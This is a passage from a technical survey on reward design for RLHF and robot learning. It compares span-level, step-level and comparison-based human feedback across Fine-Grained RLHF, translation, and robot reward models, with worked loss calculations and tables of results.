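
- k is the reward model, and j is the segment that it scores. The relevance model divides the answer into sub-sentences, the factuality model divides it into sentences, and the completeness model treats it as one segment.
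- R_k(x, y, j) is the score that model k gives to segment j of answer y to question x.
- w_k is the weight of model k. The standard weights are 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.
- T(k, j) is the position of the last token in the segment. The bracket equals 1 at that token and 0 everywhere else, so each score arrives as soon as its segment ends.

The second part is a penalty for moving away from the initial model. If the initial model gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the current policy gives it 0.4, the penalty is β · ln 2, or about 0.21 with the β of 0.3 used here. The penalty keeps the text fluent by discouraging wording to which the initial model gives a very low probability.

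Wu and colleagues illustrate the first part with the question of whether water boils faster at high altitudes. The model's answer has two sentences. The first, that water takes longer to boil there, is wrong, and the second, that it boils at a lower temperature, is correct.

| | End of sentence 1 | End of sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Factuality | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Completeness | | +0.3 |
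| Total | −0.2 | +1.1 |

A policy-gradient method that weighted each sentence by its return-to-go would make the false sentence more likely, because its return-to-go is −0.2 + 1.1 = 0.9. PPO avoids this by comparing the rewards with its value network's predictions. Suppose the network predicted a remaining reward of 1.2 before the first sentence and 1.1 after it. Leaving out the penalty, the first sentence has an advantage of −0.2 + 1.1 − 1.2 = −0.3, and the second has an advantage of 1.1 − 1.1 = 0. PPO therefore makes the false sentence less likely and does not adjust the probability of the true one. If the answer received only a single score at the end, the value network would have to infer that the false sentence had lowered it.

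PPO calculates each token's advantage from the surprises at that token and later ones, where a surprise is a reward or a change in expected reward that the value network did not predict. It shrinks each later surprise by a factor of λ for every token of distance. With λ = 0.95, a surprise 50 tokens later counts for 8% of its size, and with λ = 0.99 it counts for 61%. A search over settings selected 0.95 for Fine-Grained RLHF and 0.99 for the policy trained on preferences. The higher value suits the preference score, which arrives only at the last token and has to influence text much further back.

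The extra reward models added only about 1% to the training time. The whole run took about 15 hours on two GPUs.

### Results against preference training

People compared the resulting policies on 200 test questions. Fine-Grained RLHF made fewer factual errors and produced relevant text more often than the policy trained on overall preferences. Compared with the initial model, preference training also reduced factual errors, but it made the answers less relevant. On completeness, Fine-Grained RLHF won 19.5% of the comparisons with the preference policy, lost 9.5% and tied 71%.

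Annotators judging the answers overall rated Fine-Grained RLHF better on 61 of 200 questions (30.5%) and worse on 49 (24.5%), with 90 ties (45%). If the two policies were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance almost three times in ten. On completeness, Fine-Grained RLHF won 39 comparisons and lost 19, a split that chance would produce only about once in 80 tests. Fine-Grained RLHF therefore clearly did better on completeness, one of the qualities it was trained to improve, but the evidence that people preferred its answers overall is weak.

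Even a tie on overall quality would be notable, because only the preference policy was trained to maximise that judgement. Its reward model could barely predict the annotators' choices, which may be one reason for the result. A better reward model might have closed or reversed the gap.

Fine-Grained RLHF also produced more factual and more complete answers than a version of T5-large fine-tuned on human-written answers to all the training questions. The human-written answers took more than twice as much annotation time per question as the feedback.

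### How the weights changed the answers

Wu and colleagues varied the weight on relevance and kept the other two fixed. In the table, the relevance and factuality columns show the share of segments that the reward models classified as clean, and the completeness column shows the average output of the completeness model.

| Weight on relevance | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Mean length |
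|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 110 |

A lower weight on relevance led to longer answers that were more factual and complete but contained more irrelevant text. This is probably because the policy could then gain reward by adding true but irrelevant sentences. If a true sentence has two sub-sentences and the relevance model marks both as irrelevant, the sentence earns 0.5 for factuality and loses twice the relevance weight. Its total is −0.3 at a weight of 0.4, −0.1 at 0.3 and +0.1 at 0.2, so the policy gains by adding it only at the lowest weight. Factuality probably also rose because the longer answers took more of their text from the passages, and a sentence copied from them word for word is very likely to be true.

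In an ablation, Wu and colleagues removed one reward model at a time, which had larger effects. These figures come from the development questions, so they differ slightly from those above.

| Reward models in training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
| Without factuality | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
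| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

Without the relevance model, the mean length rose from 102 to 179 because the policy copied large parts of the passages. When asked how much it cost to raise the *Costa Concordia*, a cruise ship that sank off Italy in 2012, this policy described the salvage in detail and then gave the total cost of the disaster twice. Without the factuality model, the policy answered in one sentence that raising the ship had cost about $2 billion. The passages give that figure for the entire disaster, including compensation and scrapping.

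The relevance and completeness scores also moved in opposite directions during ordinary training. Relevance rose for the first 250 steps and then fell, while completeness fell first and then rose. An answer can always be made more complete by including more of the passages, or more relevant by cutting everything except the direct answer. So besides identifying bad segments, the relevance labels keep the other two rewards from making answers longer and longer.

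### The same total, paid earlier

Wu and colleagues ran a second experiment, on toxic language, that better isolates the effect of reward timing. They trained GPT-2 large, an early language model from OpenAI, to continue prompts that tend to provoke offensive text. Perspective, a classifier trained on millions of online comments that people had rated for toxicity, scored the text from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (toxic). One policy received a single reward at the end of its text, equal to 1 minus the score. The other received a reward after every sentence, equal to the score before that sentence minus the score after it.

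Let T(j) be the toxicity score after j sentences. For a text of n sentences, the sentence rewards add up to

[T(0) − T(1)] + [T(1) − T(2)] + … + [T(n−1) − T(n)] = T(0) − T(n)

because every score in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The single reward is 1 − T(n). The two totals differ by 1 − T(0), which doesn't depend on what the policy writes. Each sentence reward is a change in a function of the state, as in potential-based shaping, so both policies have the same goal and only the timing of the reward differs.

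Suppose T(0) is 0 and the score is 0.1 after the first sentence, 0.6 after the second and 0.5 after the third. The sentence rewards are −0.1, −0.5 and +0.1, which add up to −0.5. The single reward would be 0.5, which is 1 higher. The sentence rewards show that the second sentence caused most of the toxicity, which can't be seen from the single reward. The third sentence receives a small positive reward because it diluted the toxicity of the text before it.

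To measure toxicity, Wu and colleagues sampled four continuations of each test prompt, took the highest score of the four and averaged this over all prompts. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger language model predicts the text, so a lower value suggests more fluent writing.

| | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| One reward at the end | 0.130 | 11.75 |
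| A reward after every sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

The sentence rewards reduced toxicity by 0.111, compared with 0.062 for the single reward, in fewer training steps and with almost no change in perplexity. The texts were at most 48 tokens long, so an episode can't have contained many sentences. The improvement with so few sentences agrees with the theoretical finding that most of the benefit of splitting an episode comes from the first few cuts, although the theory concerned thumbs-up labels, not numerical scores.

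The two runs differed in the penalty for moving away from the initial model as well as in timing. Wu and colleagues tuned each run separately and chose settings that gave similar perplexity. The penalty had a weight of 0.1 in the run with sentence rewards and 0.3 in the other. They also found that a higher weight leads to more toxic text, so the weaker penalty may explain part of the gap in toxicity. It can't easily explain why the run with sentence rewards also produced more fluent text.

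### The combination nobody trained on

Fine-Grained RLHF is often an obvious template for adding a comparison score to step scores, because its formula can include one. The overall preference model could become a fourth reward model, with its own weight and one score at the last token. Wu and colleagues had all the data for this but used the preference model only to train the baseline policy. Their results therefore don't show whether overall preferences help a policy already trained with span labels, or how much weight those preferences should get.

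The closest evidence is the run without the completeness model, which removes the only score for the whole answer. Adding that score to the two segment scores raised completeness from 0.123 to 0.266 and factuality from 0.799 to 0.825, but lowered relevance from 0.565 to 0.516. The answers also overlapped slightly more with the human-written ones. So a score for the whole answer can contribute something that the segment scores miss. But the completeness, factuality and relevance figures come from the reward models themselves, and no person judged the answers from this run. Completeness is also a narrower target than overall preference, which already reflects relevance and accuracy. Adding an overall preference score to the segment scores could therefore penalise the same false sentence twice.

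A direct test would train one policy on span labels, one on comparisons and one on both, with the same total annotation time for each. People who had not labelled the training data would then compare the three policies' answers.

### Later work with human span labels

CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, came close to running this test. Four annotators read pairs of long answers by Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. They highlighted the spans they liked or disliked, ticked reasons for each one and then chose the better answer. This took 455 seconds per pair, 9% longer than the 419 seconds needed to choose the better answer without marking spans. Most of the time presumably goes on reading, so anyone already collecting comparisons of long answers can add span labels with little extra time.

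The annotators agreed moderately when choosing between answers (a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but hardly at all on the exact spans. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that the differences in spans aren't real disagreement, because the annotators weren't asked to mark every fault and might well accept one another's marks. A classifier like those in Fine-Grained RLHF would still have trouble with such labels, since it would learn to treat every unmarked span as clean.

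CH-Wang and colleagues gave the annotated answer back to Llama instead of training a classifier. Llama rewrote one disliked span at a time, from left to right. An answer with five disliked spans becomes a chain of six versions, and each neighbouring pair is a training example in which the later version is better. This turns a span label into a comparison of two whole answers that differ mainly in one place. They then fine-tuned Llama on these pairs with methods related to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of answers without a reward model. DPO uses the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, and the text before the edit cancels out because it is identical in both. The comparison can therefore credit only the edited span and the text after it.

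Human judges compared answers from the different policies, and CH-Wang and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings.

| Training data | Elo from human judges |
|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | 1383 |
| Human choices between two answers | 1465 |
| Original answer and first edit | 1525 |
| Original answer and final rewrite | 1612 |
| Every step of the chain | 1634 |

The full chain scored 169 points higher than ordinary comparisons, which corresponds to winning about 73% of the time. The study was small, with 277 annotated answers for training and 263 human comparisons spread over seven policies, so the 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from 4 points to 247. The full chain trained on 1,303 pairs and the other methods on 277, but a version limited to 277 pairs still reached 1620. The full chain's 22-point lead over the final rewrite alone was not statistically significant.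 Most of the gain therefore seems to come from having a rewritten answer that fixes the annotator's complaints, and the individual steps seem to add little or nothing.

However, nobody checked that each version in the chain was better than the one before it, and a half-edited answer may be inconsistent in style or purpose. Standard DPO sometimes failed completely on these pairs, so CH-Wang and colleagues used a variant designed for very similar pairs. They also had human choices between the same answers that they annotated with spans, but they did not use those choices to train the policies that learned from edits. As in Fine-Grained RLHF, they compared the two kinds of judgement with each other and did not combine them.

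Machine translation has much larger collections of human span labels, because professional translators mark errors in the output of competing systems every year as part of a public evaluation. Each error has a severity, worth 1 point for most minor errors and 5 for a major one, and a translation's overall score is the sum. Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, used about 28,000 annotated English–German translations and 31,000 Chinese–English ones to fine-tune a translation model directly, without reinforcement learning. Their method, Training with Annotations, uses a different loss for each part of a translation:

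- Before the first error, the model learns to reproduce the text, as in ordinary fine-tuning.
- For an error span, the loss is −|w| · ln(1 − p), where w is the severity and p is the probability that the model gives to the whole span.
- Correct text after the first error has no effect on training.

For a major error with w = 5, the loss is 3.47 when p is 0.5 and 0.26 when p is 0.05. The probability of a span is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the model can reduce the loss by making a single token unlikely. This matters because an error span usually contains harmless tokens. If "disguise" is the wrong word and the model writes it as "dis" and "guise", the mistake is starting with "dis", because "guise" is the right way to continue after it.

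Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues leave out the correct text after an error because it continues a sentence that the improved model should no longer write. This step alone reduced translation error, as measured automatically by MetricX, from 3.33 to 2.94 on English–German, but made almost no difference on Chinese–English. The argument for leaving this text out applies less to Fine-Grained RLHF, which rewards correct text after an error, because there the policy wrote the error itself and needs to learn how to continue from it.

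They compared their method with DPO trained on pairs of translations ranked by their summed error scores. Both methods started from the same human labels, but DPO used them only to rank whole translations. The span method did better on English–German, with an error score of 2.94 against 3.79. On Chinese–English, the two methods had nearly equal MetricX scores, 4.09 and 4.07, but the span method did clearly better on a second measure, COMET. Summing the labels before training therefore discarded useful information, at least for English–German. The comparison did not test separate human judgements of whole translations, which may contain information that the spans lack.

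Reinforcement learning needs labels for text that the policy writes during training, so it can't use a fixed set of human annotations directly. Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, got these labels from xCOMET, a model that predicts error spans and their severity. They trained translation models with PPO, using either a reward for each token or one score for the whole translation. Professional translators rated translations from the two kinds of model about equally on an older test set with short sentences. On a newer set with longer texts, the models trained with token rewards scored 2.3 points higher out of 100, and the gains were largest for the longest texts. We would expect this pattern if dense rewards help mainly by making credit assignment easier, since a short sentence has few tokens to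 divide credit among.

However, predicted spans can be poor substitutes for human ones. When Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro mark errors in their own model's translations, its spans matched human annotators' with an F1 score of only 19 out of 100. Ramos and colleagues used xCOMET instead, so their rewards weren't necessarily as inaccurate, but a pipeline with model-written span labels needs its own check against human annotations.

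Other recent methods produce dense rewards without span labels. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, start a new segment wherever the language model is unsure which token comes next. They score each segment and train the average score to predict which of two whole answers people preferred. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) also uses only labels for whole answers, and adds terms to the training loss so that the score partway through an answer behaves like an expectation of the final score. Both methods are cheaper than paying people to mark spans, but the way they assign credit within an answer depends on assumptions about how the scores of its parts relate to the score of the whole.

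The best evidence for asking people for both kinds of judgement comes from evaluating translations, not from training. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) describes a procedure in which annotators mark error spans and their severity, then give the translation an overall score. It reports that scores calculated from the spans alone were worse than those that also used the overall judgement, and that the procedure was 32% faster than the detailed error marking that professional translators normally do. Marking the errors first seems to help people judge the whole translation, and their overall score contains information that the sum of the errors misses.

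## Training one reward model on both kinds of label

Wu et al. and CH-Wang et al. collected step labels and comparisons from the same annotators, but neither group trained a single policy on both. One way to do that is to fit one reward model to both kinds of label. The comparisons then constrain the value of a whole episode, and the step labels indicate how to distribute that value across its steps. The loss must handle both step labels such as "the reach was good" and comparisons such as "trajectory A is better than trajectory B".

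### Every label as a noisy choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe many kinds of feedback with one formula. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice among options, where each option stands for some behaviour of the robot. When a person switches a robot off, for example, one option is the trajectory that the robot was about to follow, and the other is the same trajectory cut short, with the robot standing still from then on. The person chooses option c with probability

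P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that c stands for, and the sum runs over all the options c′. The number β measures how reliably people choose the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the best one.

For a comparison of two trajectories, the formula reduces to σ(β · [R(A) − R(B)]), which is the Bradley–Terry model with a reliability factor β. For praise and punishment, the options are "good", which stands for what the robot did, and "bad", which stands for what the person expected it to do. Jeon and colleagues write this for whole trajectories, but the same form works for one step. If b is the reward of the step the person expected, the person labels step t as good with probability σ(β · [r(t) − b]).

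The correct term in the brackets depends on how annotators read the question. With b = 0, the label refers to the immediate reward. If annotators judge by advantage, the brackets should contain the advantage instead. Jeon and colleagues mention a variant for forward-looking feedback that replaces an action's reward with its value under an optimal policy.

If people's mistakes on different labels are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of its labels. Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into a sum, which is the joint loss:

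loss = Σ −ln σ(β_c · [R(winner) − R(loser)]) + Σ −ln σ(β_s · y · [r(t) − b])

- The sum on the left covers the comparisons, and β_c is their reliability.
- The sum on the right covers the step labels, and β_s is their reliability.
- y is 1 for "good" and −1 for "bad".
- R is the sum of the step rewards r(t), so both kinds of label constrain the same function.

The joint loss makes the strong assumption that errors in the two kinds of label are independent. An annotator who overlooks a collision will probably label that movement as fine and also prefer the clip that contains it, so the loss counts one oversight as two pieces of evidence.

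### What the step labels settle

In the earlier cup example, a person preferred trajectory A, and three ways of assigning rewards to its steps fitted that choice equally well. Suppose the person also labels the reach as good. With b = 0 and both reliabilities equal to 1, this label adds −ln σ(2) = 0.127 to the loss of (2, 0, 0) and −ln σ(0) = 0.693 to the loss of (0, 0, 2), so (2, 0, 0) now fits the feedback better.

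However, the label adds almost nothing to the loss of (5, −6, 3), because a reward of 5 for the reach fits the label even better. This assignment is the strangest, and it now has the lowest loss. A second label from the person, marking the grip as good, would rule it out.

| Step rewards for A | A preferred to B | Reach was good | Grip was good | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.693 | 0.947 |
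| (0, 0, 2) | 0.127 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.513 |
| (5, −6, 3) | 0.127 | 0.007 | 6.002 | 6.136 |

The loss for these labels keeps falling as the rewards grow, so training also needs a penalty on large rewards. Suppose the penalty is half the sum of the squared step rewards, and B's rewards stay at zero. With the comparison alone, the best assignment is (0.29, 0.29, 0.29), which splits the credit equally. Adding both step labels changes it to (0.57, 0.57, 0.21). The placing loses credit, although nobody criticised it, because the two labelled steps now account for most of the preference. If the annotator forgot to label the placing, the model has learnt something false from the missing label. This is another reason to require an explicit answer for every unit.

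Jeon and colleagues also consider asking a person to pick the best part of a trajectory. The probability of picking the reach is e² / (e² + 1 + 1) = 0.79 under (2, 0, 0) and 1 / (1 + 1 + e²) = 0.11 under (0, 0, 2). The losses are 0.24 and 2.24, a difference of 2.0, so one pick separates the two assignments much more strongly than one "good" label, for which the losses differ by only 0.57. Adding the same amount to every step's reward doesn't change the probabilities, so this question needs no baseline, but the answer also can't show whether the best movement was any good.

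### How much each kind of label counts

The reliabilities β_c and β_s determine how strongly each label affects the rewards. Suppose people compare two trajectories correctly 90% of the time when one is worth 1 more than the other, but label a step correctly only 70% of the time when it is worth 1 more than the baseline. Solving σ(β) = 0.9 gives β_c = 2.2, and σ(β) = 0.7 gives β_s = 0.85. Early in training, when the model's scores are all about equal, the slope of each loss is β/2. A comparison then has 2.6 times as strong an effect on the difference between its two scores as a step label has on its step's reward.

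With b = 0, doubling every reward and halving both reliabilities leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so it is enough to fix β_c at 1 and estimate β_s. The estimate should come from held-out labels, because a flexible model can fit its training labels almost perfectly, which would make them look far more reliable than they are.

Many pipelines instead multiply each loss by a weight, which has a different meaning. A weight of 3 on the step loss treats every step label as if three people had given it independently. Collecting more labels of one kind also increases their influence. An answer with twenty sentences can have twenty step labels and only one comparison, so the step labels can dominate the total loss even if each one is unreliable. If one annotator gave all twenty in the same careless mood, they contain less information than twenty independent labels would, but the loss still counts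 them as independent.

The formula also assumes that people rarely make mistakes when the difference is large. If someone accidentally clicks "bad" on a step with a reward of 5, that label adds 5.0 to the loss, and the model can reduce this only by lowering a correct reward. Christiano and colleagues limit this loss by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Every answer then has a probability of at least 0.05, so no label can add more than −ln 0.05 = 3.0. The same correction works for step labels.

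### Tests with simulated people

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *REWARD LEARNING FROM MULTIPLE FEEDBACK TYPES*, trained reward models on six kinds of feedback, mostly for simulated robots and driving tasks. A program produced all the feedback from the tasks' true rewards, so no people took part. The six kinds were:

- ratings of a clip from 1 to 10
- comparisons of two clips
- demonstrations
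- corrections, which replace a clip with a better one
- descriptions, which give a score to a group of similar states and actions
- comparisons of two such groups

Descriptions are the closest of the six kinds of feedback to step labels, because each one applied to a single typical state and action, while clips had up to 50 steps.

Metz and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry loss for comparisons and squared error for ratings and descriptions. Squared error also fits into the joint loss, because if a rating contains normally distributed noise with standard deviation s, its negative log-probability is (rating − prediction)² / (2s²) plus a constant. Noisier ratings therefore count for less.

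When the feedback contained no errors, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally led to the best policies, although demonstrations did better on a swimming robot. This result probably overstates the advantage of dense labels, because the simulation scored each description with the average true reward of the group, which no human annotator could supply.

Metz and colleagues combined the six kinds by training a separate reward function on each and using them as an ensemble. This is simple, but it loses the main advantage of a joint loss. In the cup example, a reward function trained only on comparisons could learn (0, 0, 2). Averaging it with one that learnt (2, 0, 0) from step labels gives (1, 0, 1), so half the error remains. In a joint model, the loss on the step label penalises (0, 0, 2) during training.

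Karalus (2024), in *Tell me why*, did train one reward model on both kinds of feedback, again with a simulated annotator. The annotator chose the better of two clips and marked the steps in each clip that mattered for the choice. A mark doesn't show whether a step was good or bad, and the model has to learn that from the comparisons. Training therefore compares the marks with a measure of how much each step matters to the reward model:

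1. Make several copies of a step with small random changes to its state and action.
2. Calculate how strongly the predicted reward responds to changes in each part of the state and action, and average over the copies.
3. Add up the absolute values to get one importance score for the step.
4. Use a classification loss to make the scores high for marked steps and low for the others.

The total loss is the Bradley–Terry loss plus a weighted loss for the marks and a weighted penalty on the importance scores. The penalty is there because people usually mention only a few steps when they explain a choice. Karalus took rough values for the weights from similar methods and checked them briefly, so the weights don't reflect how reliable the annotator was.

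Karalus tested this on three simulated walking and running robots, with 700 comparisons each, and reports that the marks can speed up learning relative to PEBBLE, a method that learns from comparisons alone.

The importance score measures how sensitive the reward is to small changes, not how large the reward is. If a model gives every possible reach a reward of exactly 2, the sensitivity there is zero, so the reach would count as unimportant even if it decided the comparison. A direct label such as "the reach was good" avoids this problem because it applies to the reward itself.

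All the feedback in both papers came from a single true reward, as the joint loss assumes, so their results can't show whether people's step labels and comparisons are consistent enough for one reward function to explain both.

### Predicted progress plus comparisons

Larger experiments in robotics replace human step labels with estimates of progress. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model of this kind on more than a million videos of robots and people doing tasks. Their model, Robometer, is a version of Qwen3-VL-4B, which processes images and text. Given a task description and a video, it predicts progress at every frame on a scale from 0 to 1. When it receives two videos, it also predicts which one shows the task done better.

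Most of the labels come from elapsed time, recorded outcomes and edited videos:

| Label | Source |
|---|---|
| Progress at frame t of T | t/T in a successful demonstration |
| This attempt is better than that one | Recorded success or failure, or an existing progress score |
| This video fits the task better | A second video that shows a different task |
| This version is better than that one | A copy of the video with part of it reversed |

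Some of the existing scores came from people evaluating robots for another project, but Liang and colleagues didn't ask anyone to compare videos. The training loss is the equally weighted sum of a progress loss, a comparison loss and a loss for recognising success.

They tested three versions on new videos from scenes that were not in the training data.

| Training | Progress follows time in successful videos | Rank correlation | Gap between success and failure |
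|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress and comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| The same, with failed attempts added | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The rank correlation, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs of attempts at the same task that a model's final scores put in the right order, minus the share they put in the wrong order. If there are no ties, the three values mean the models ordered about 66%, 77% and 82% of pairs correctly. Training on comparisons hardly changed how predicted progress developed within a successful video, but it helped a great deal in telling good attempts from bad ones.

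Failed attempts are hard to use without comparisons, because elapsed time is a poor measure of progress when the robot fails. A comparison only requires knowing that a successful attempt is better than a failed one.

Unlike the joint loss above, Robometer's loss uses a separate output to predict the preference and doesn't require it to agree with the predicted progress. The two outputs share only the network underneath. Liang and colleagues also tried a Bradley–Terry loss, which scores each video separately and predicts the preference from the difference in scores. The rank correlation was 0.325 with that loss and 0.643 with the separate output. They attribute the gap partly to the separate output receiving both videos at once, so it can compare them directly.

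They also checked whether better ranking leads to better policies, using two simulated tasks that were not in the reward models' training data. They trained the three versions on a much smaller dataset of 1,709 successful simulated demonstrations, and added 1,929 failed attempts for the third version. Policies learnt fastest with the version that used comparisons and failed attempts, needing between a quarter and a half of the practice they needed with a reward for success alone.

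### A controlled test with stalls and drops

*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit from adding comparisons to progress labels, but a large benefit from adding labels for local changes in progress. Elapsed time is a misleading progress label when a robot stalls or moves further from completing the task, because it keeps rising. If a cup slips out of the gripper, an annotator may struggle to tell whether the task is now 30% or 40% complete, but it is clearly less complete than before. Nie and colleagues therefore label when such events happen and train the model only on the direction of the change.

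| Event | Requirement for predicted progress |
|---|---|
| Stall | Stay within 0.02 of its level when the stall began |
| Loss and recovery | Be at least 0.1 lower during the loss than before it and after the recovery |
| No further progress | Never rise above its level at the last advance |
| Loss without recovery | Be at least 0.1 lower after the loss than before it |

The penalty is the square of the amount by which a prediction misses its requirement. If the model predicts 0.6 before the cup slips and 0.7 afterwards, the second prediction should have been at most 0.5, so it misses by 0.2 and the penalty is 0.04. This part of the loss has a weight of 10.

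Human annotators and a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, independently labelled a large collection of real robot recordings in this way. On one set of 8,146 recordings, they agreed on the main type of event 88% of the time. The controlled test used simulated tasks, and it is less clear how many of its labels came from people. In the simulated examples that Nie and colleagues show, people labelled the successful attempts, but nobody checked the machine labels on the failed ones.

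All the reward models in the test started from the same network, which had been trained on elapsed-time labels from 2,000 successful attempts. Each was then trained for 2,000 more updates on a different mix of labels. The comparisons and the event labels came from the same 2,559 additional attempts, which had either failed, or succeeded after a stall or a loss. Each comparison paired a success with a failure at the same task.

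Policies then learnt four tasks, with five training runs per task and changes in predicted progress as an extra reward. The main score is the success rate averaged over all of training, so policies that learn faster score higher.

| Labels used in the further updates | Average success during training | Success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model, only a reward for success | 14.9% | 27.1% |
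| Progress | 19.6% | 46.1% |
| Progress and comparisons | 19.4% | 46.9% |
| Local relations | 8.3% | 17.9% |
| Progress and local relations | 36.7% | 74.7% |

Another version was trained on the same mix of recordings as the best one, but without the loss for local relations. It scored 19.1%, so the improvement came from the labels rather than the additional videos.

Results varied widely between runs. The 17-point gain from local relations is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that comparisons don't help is much weaker. A rough 95% interval for their effect runs from −18 to +18 points, so they could still help or hurt substantially. Nie and colleagues also trained only one reward model for each mix of labels, and a second might have given different results.

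The reward model picked the successful attempt in 95% of new pairs, averaged over ten tasks. But it made these choices with a separate comparison output, while the policy's rewards came from predicted progress. Training on comparisons slightly affected predicted progress through the shared network. After a loss that the robot never recovered from, predicted progress was lower than before the loss 49% of the time, up from 42% with progress labels alone. With local relations added instead, it was lower 54% of the time, so even the best model missed the drop at nearly half the moments tested.

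### Why the output range collapsed

The model trained further on local relations alone got the direction right most often (59% of the time) but led to the worst policies. Its predictions had shrunk so much that they varied by only 0.0021 on average within an attempt, compared with 0.51 for the model trained on both progress and relations.

The form of the loss function probably explains this collapse. A model that always predicts the same number satisfies the requirements for stalls and for no further progress. When the model misses the requirement for a loss of progress, training lowers the prediction after the loss but doesn't raise the one before it, because Nie and colleagues treat the earlier prediction as fixed in that calculation. Both predictions come from the same network and often from similar images, so lowering one tends to lower the other. The required gap of 0.1 also shrinks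 for recovered losses when the predictions are close to zero. Elapsed-time labels prevent the collapse because they require predictions near 0 at the start of a successful attempt and 1 at its end.

A Bradley–Terry loss that adjusts both scores wouldn't shrink them in this way, because the loss always falls as the gap between them widens. It has the opposite problem of pushing scores too far apart, which is why the cup example needed a penalty on large rewards.

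With predictions this small, dropping the cup lowers the policy's reward by a few thousandths of a point, while finishing the task adds 1. The policy should therefore learn about as quickly as it would without a reward model. It scored 8.3%, compared with 14.9% without one, but the variation between runs is large enough to account for the difference. Anyone who trains a reward model on relative labels should check the range of its outputs as well as how often it gets the order right.

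### Why the two papers disagree

A reward model can rank whole attempts correctly and still guide a policy badly, because comparisons can improve the final score without correcting the scores before it. Suppose the arm drops the cup after 40 of 100 steps. Predicted progress continues to rise to 0.9 while the empty gripper moves towards the shelf, then falls to 0.3 in the last few steps. The final score correctly ranks this attempt below a success, so the rank correlation is as high as it can be, but the policy has received rewards for moving an empty gripper for more than 50 steps.

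This can't be the whole explanation, because Liang and colleagues also found that policies learnt faster. But their comparisons were more varied, and included videos of the wrong task and partly reversed videos as well as successes and failures. The reversed videos had progress labels that fell frame by frame, which give the same kind of information as Nie and colleagues' local relations but are artificial. These labels may account for some of the benefit that Liang and colleagues attribute to comparisons.

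They also tested their reward models on unfamiliar scenes and tasks, whereas the models in the controlled test had already trained on the tasks that the policies learnt. Comparisons across many tasks may mainly help a reward model score unfamiliar scenes and tasks.

Although both methods in the controlled test used the same recordings, the test compared detailed labels with coarse ones. A trajectory comparison showed only which attempt succeeded, while an event label also showed when something went wrong. The detailed labels may still be the better choice in practice, because they are quick to produce. In the real-robot experiments, labelling the events in five imperfect attempts took about one minute per task.

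Nie and colleagues also compared their full system with Robometer after adapting both to the same 200 recordings for each group of ten tasks. On LIBERO-10, the group that includes the four tasks above, policies trained with their rewards succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 41% for policies trained with Robometer's. On another group, policies trained with Robometer's rewards succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 66% for policies rewarded only for success. The two systems differ in their underlying networks and earlier training, so these results don't isolate the effect of comparisons.

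Applying the comparison loss directly to predicted progress would not fully solve the problem of separate outputs. If the policy's extra reward is the change in predicted progress, then without discounting these rewards add up to the final prediction minus the initial one. Comparing two totals would therefore affect only the predictions at the beginning and end of each attempt, and the drop in the middle would still need its own label.

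Comparisons may be more useful for differences that neither a success signal nor an event label captures, such as whether the arm put the cup down gently. The controlled test had no such comparisons, because every pair consisted of a success and a failure. It also didn't include a model trained on progress, local relations and comparisons together.

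## Using step feedback to shape a reward learned from comparisons

In a joint reward model, step labels and comparisons both help to define the goal. In another design, comparisons alone define the goal, and step feedback only helps the policy reach it sooner. This suits tasks where people can reliably say which of two attempts is better but react inconsistently to single movements. The procedure has four steps:

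1. **Fit the comparison reward.** Train a reward model on trajectory comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss.
2. **Fit a model of the step feedback.** Train a second model, H(s, a), to predict how a trainer would rate action a in state s, as TAMER does.
3. **Choose where H enters.** It can change the rewards, the estimated values of actions, or only the choice of actions.
4. **Reduce its weight over time.** The policy should end up following the comparison reward alone.

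### Four places for step feedback to enter

Knox and Stone, who invented TAMER, ran the classic tests of steps 3 and 4. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (2010), they noted that TAMER agents learn quickly but often level off at lower performance than agents that learn from the task's own reward. They therefore added a trained model H to SARSA(λ), an algorithm that estimates Q(s, a) and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. They tried eight versions of this combination, which they called TAMER+RL, and four worked well. In the table, β is the weight of the step feedback.

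| Entry point | Change to the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Added reward (reward shaping) | Learn from r + β · H(s, a) |
| Altered action values (Q augmentation) | Use Q + β · H both to choose actions and to update Q |
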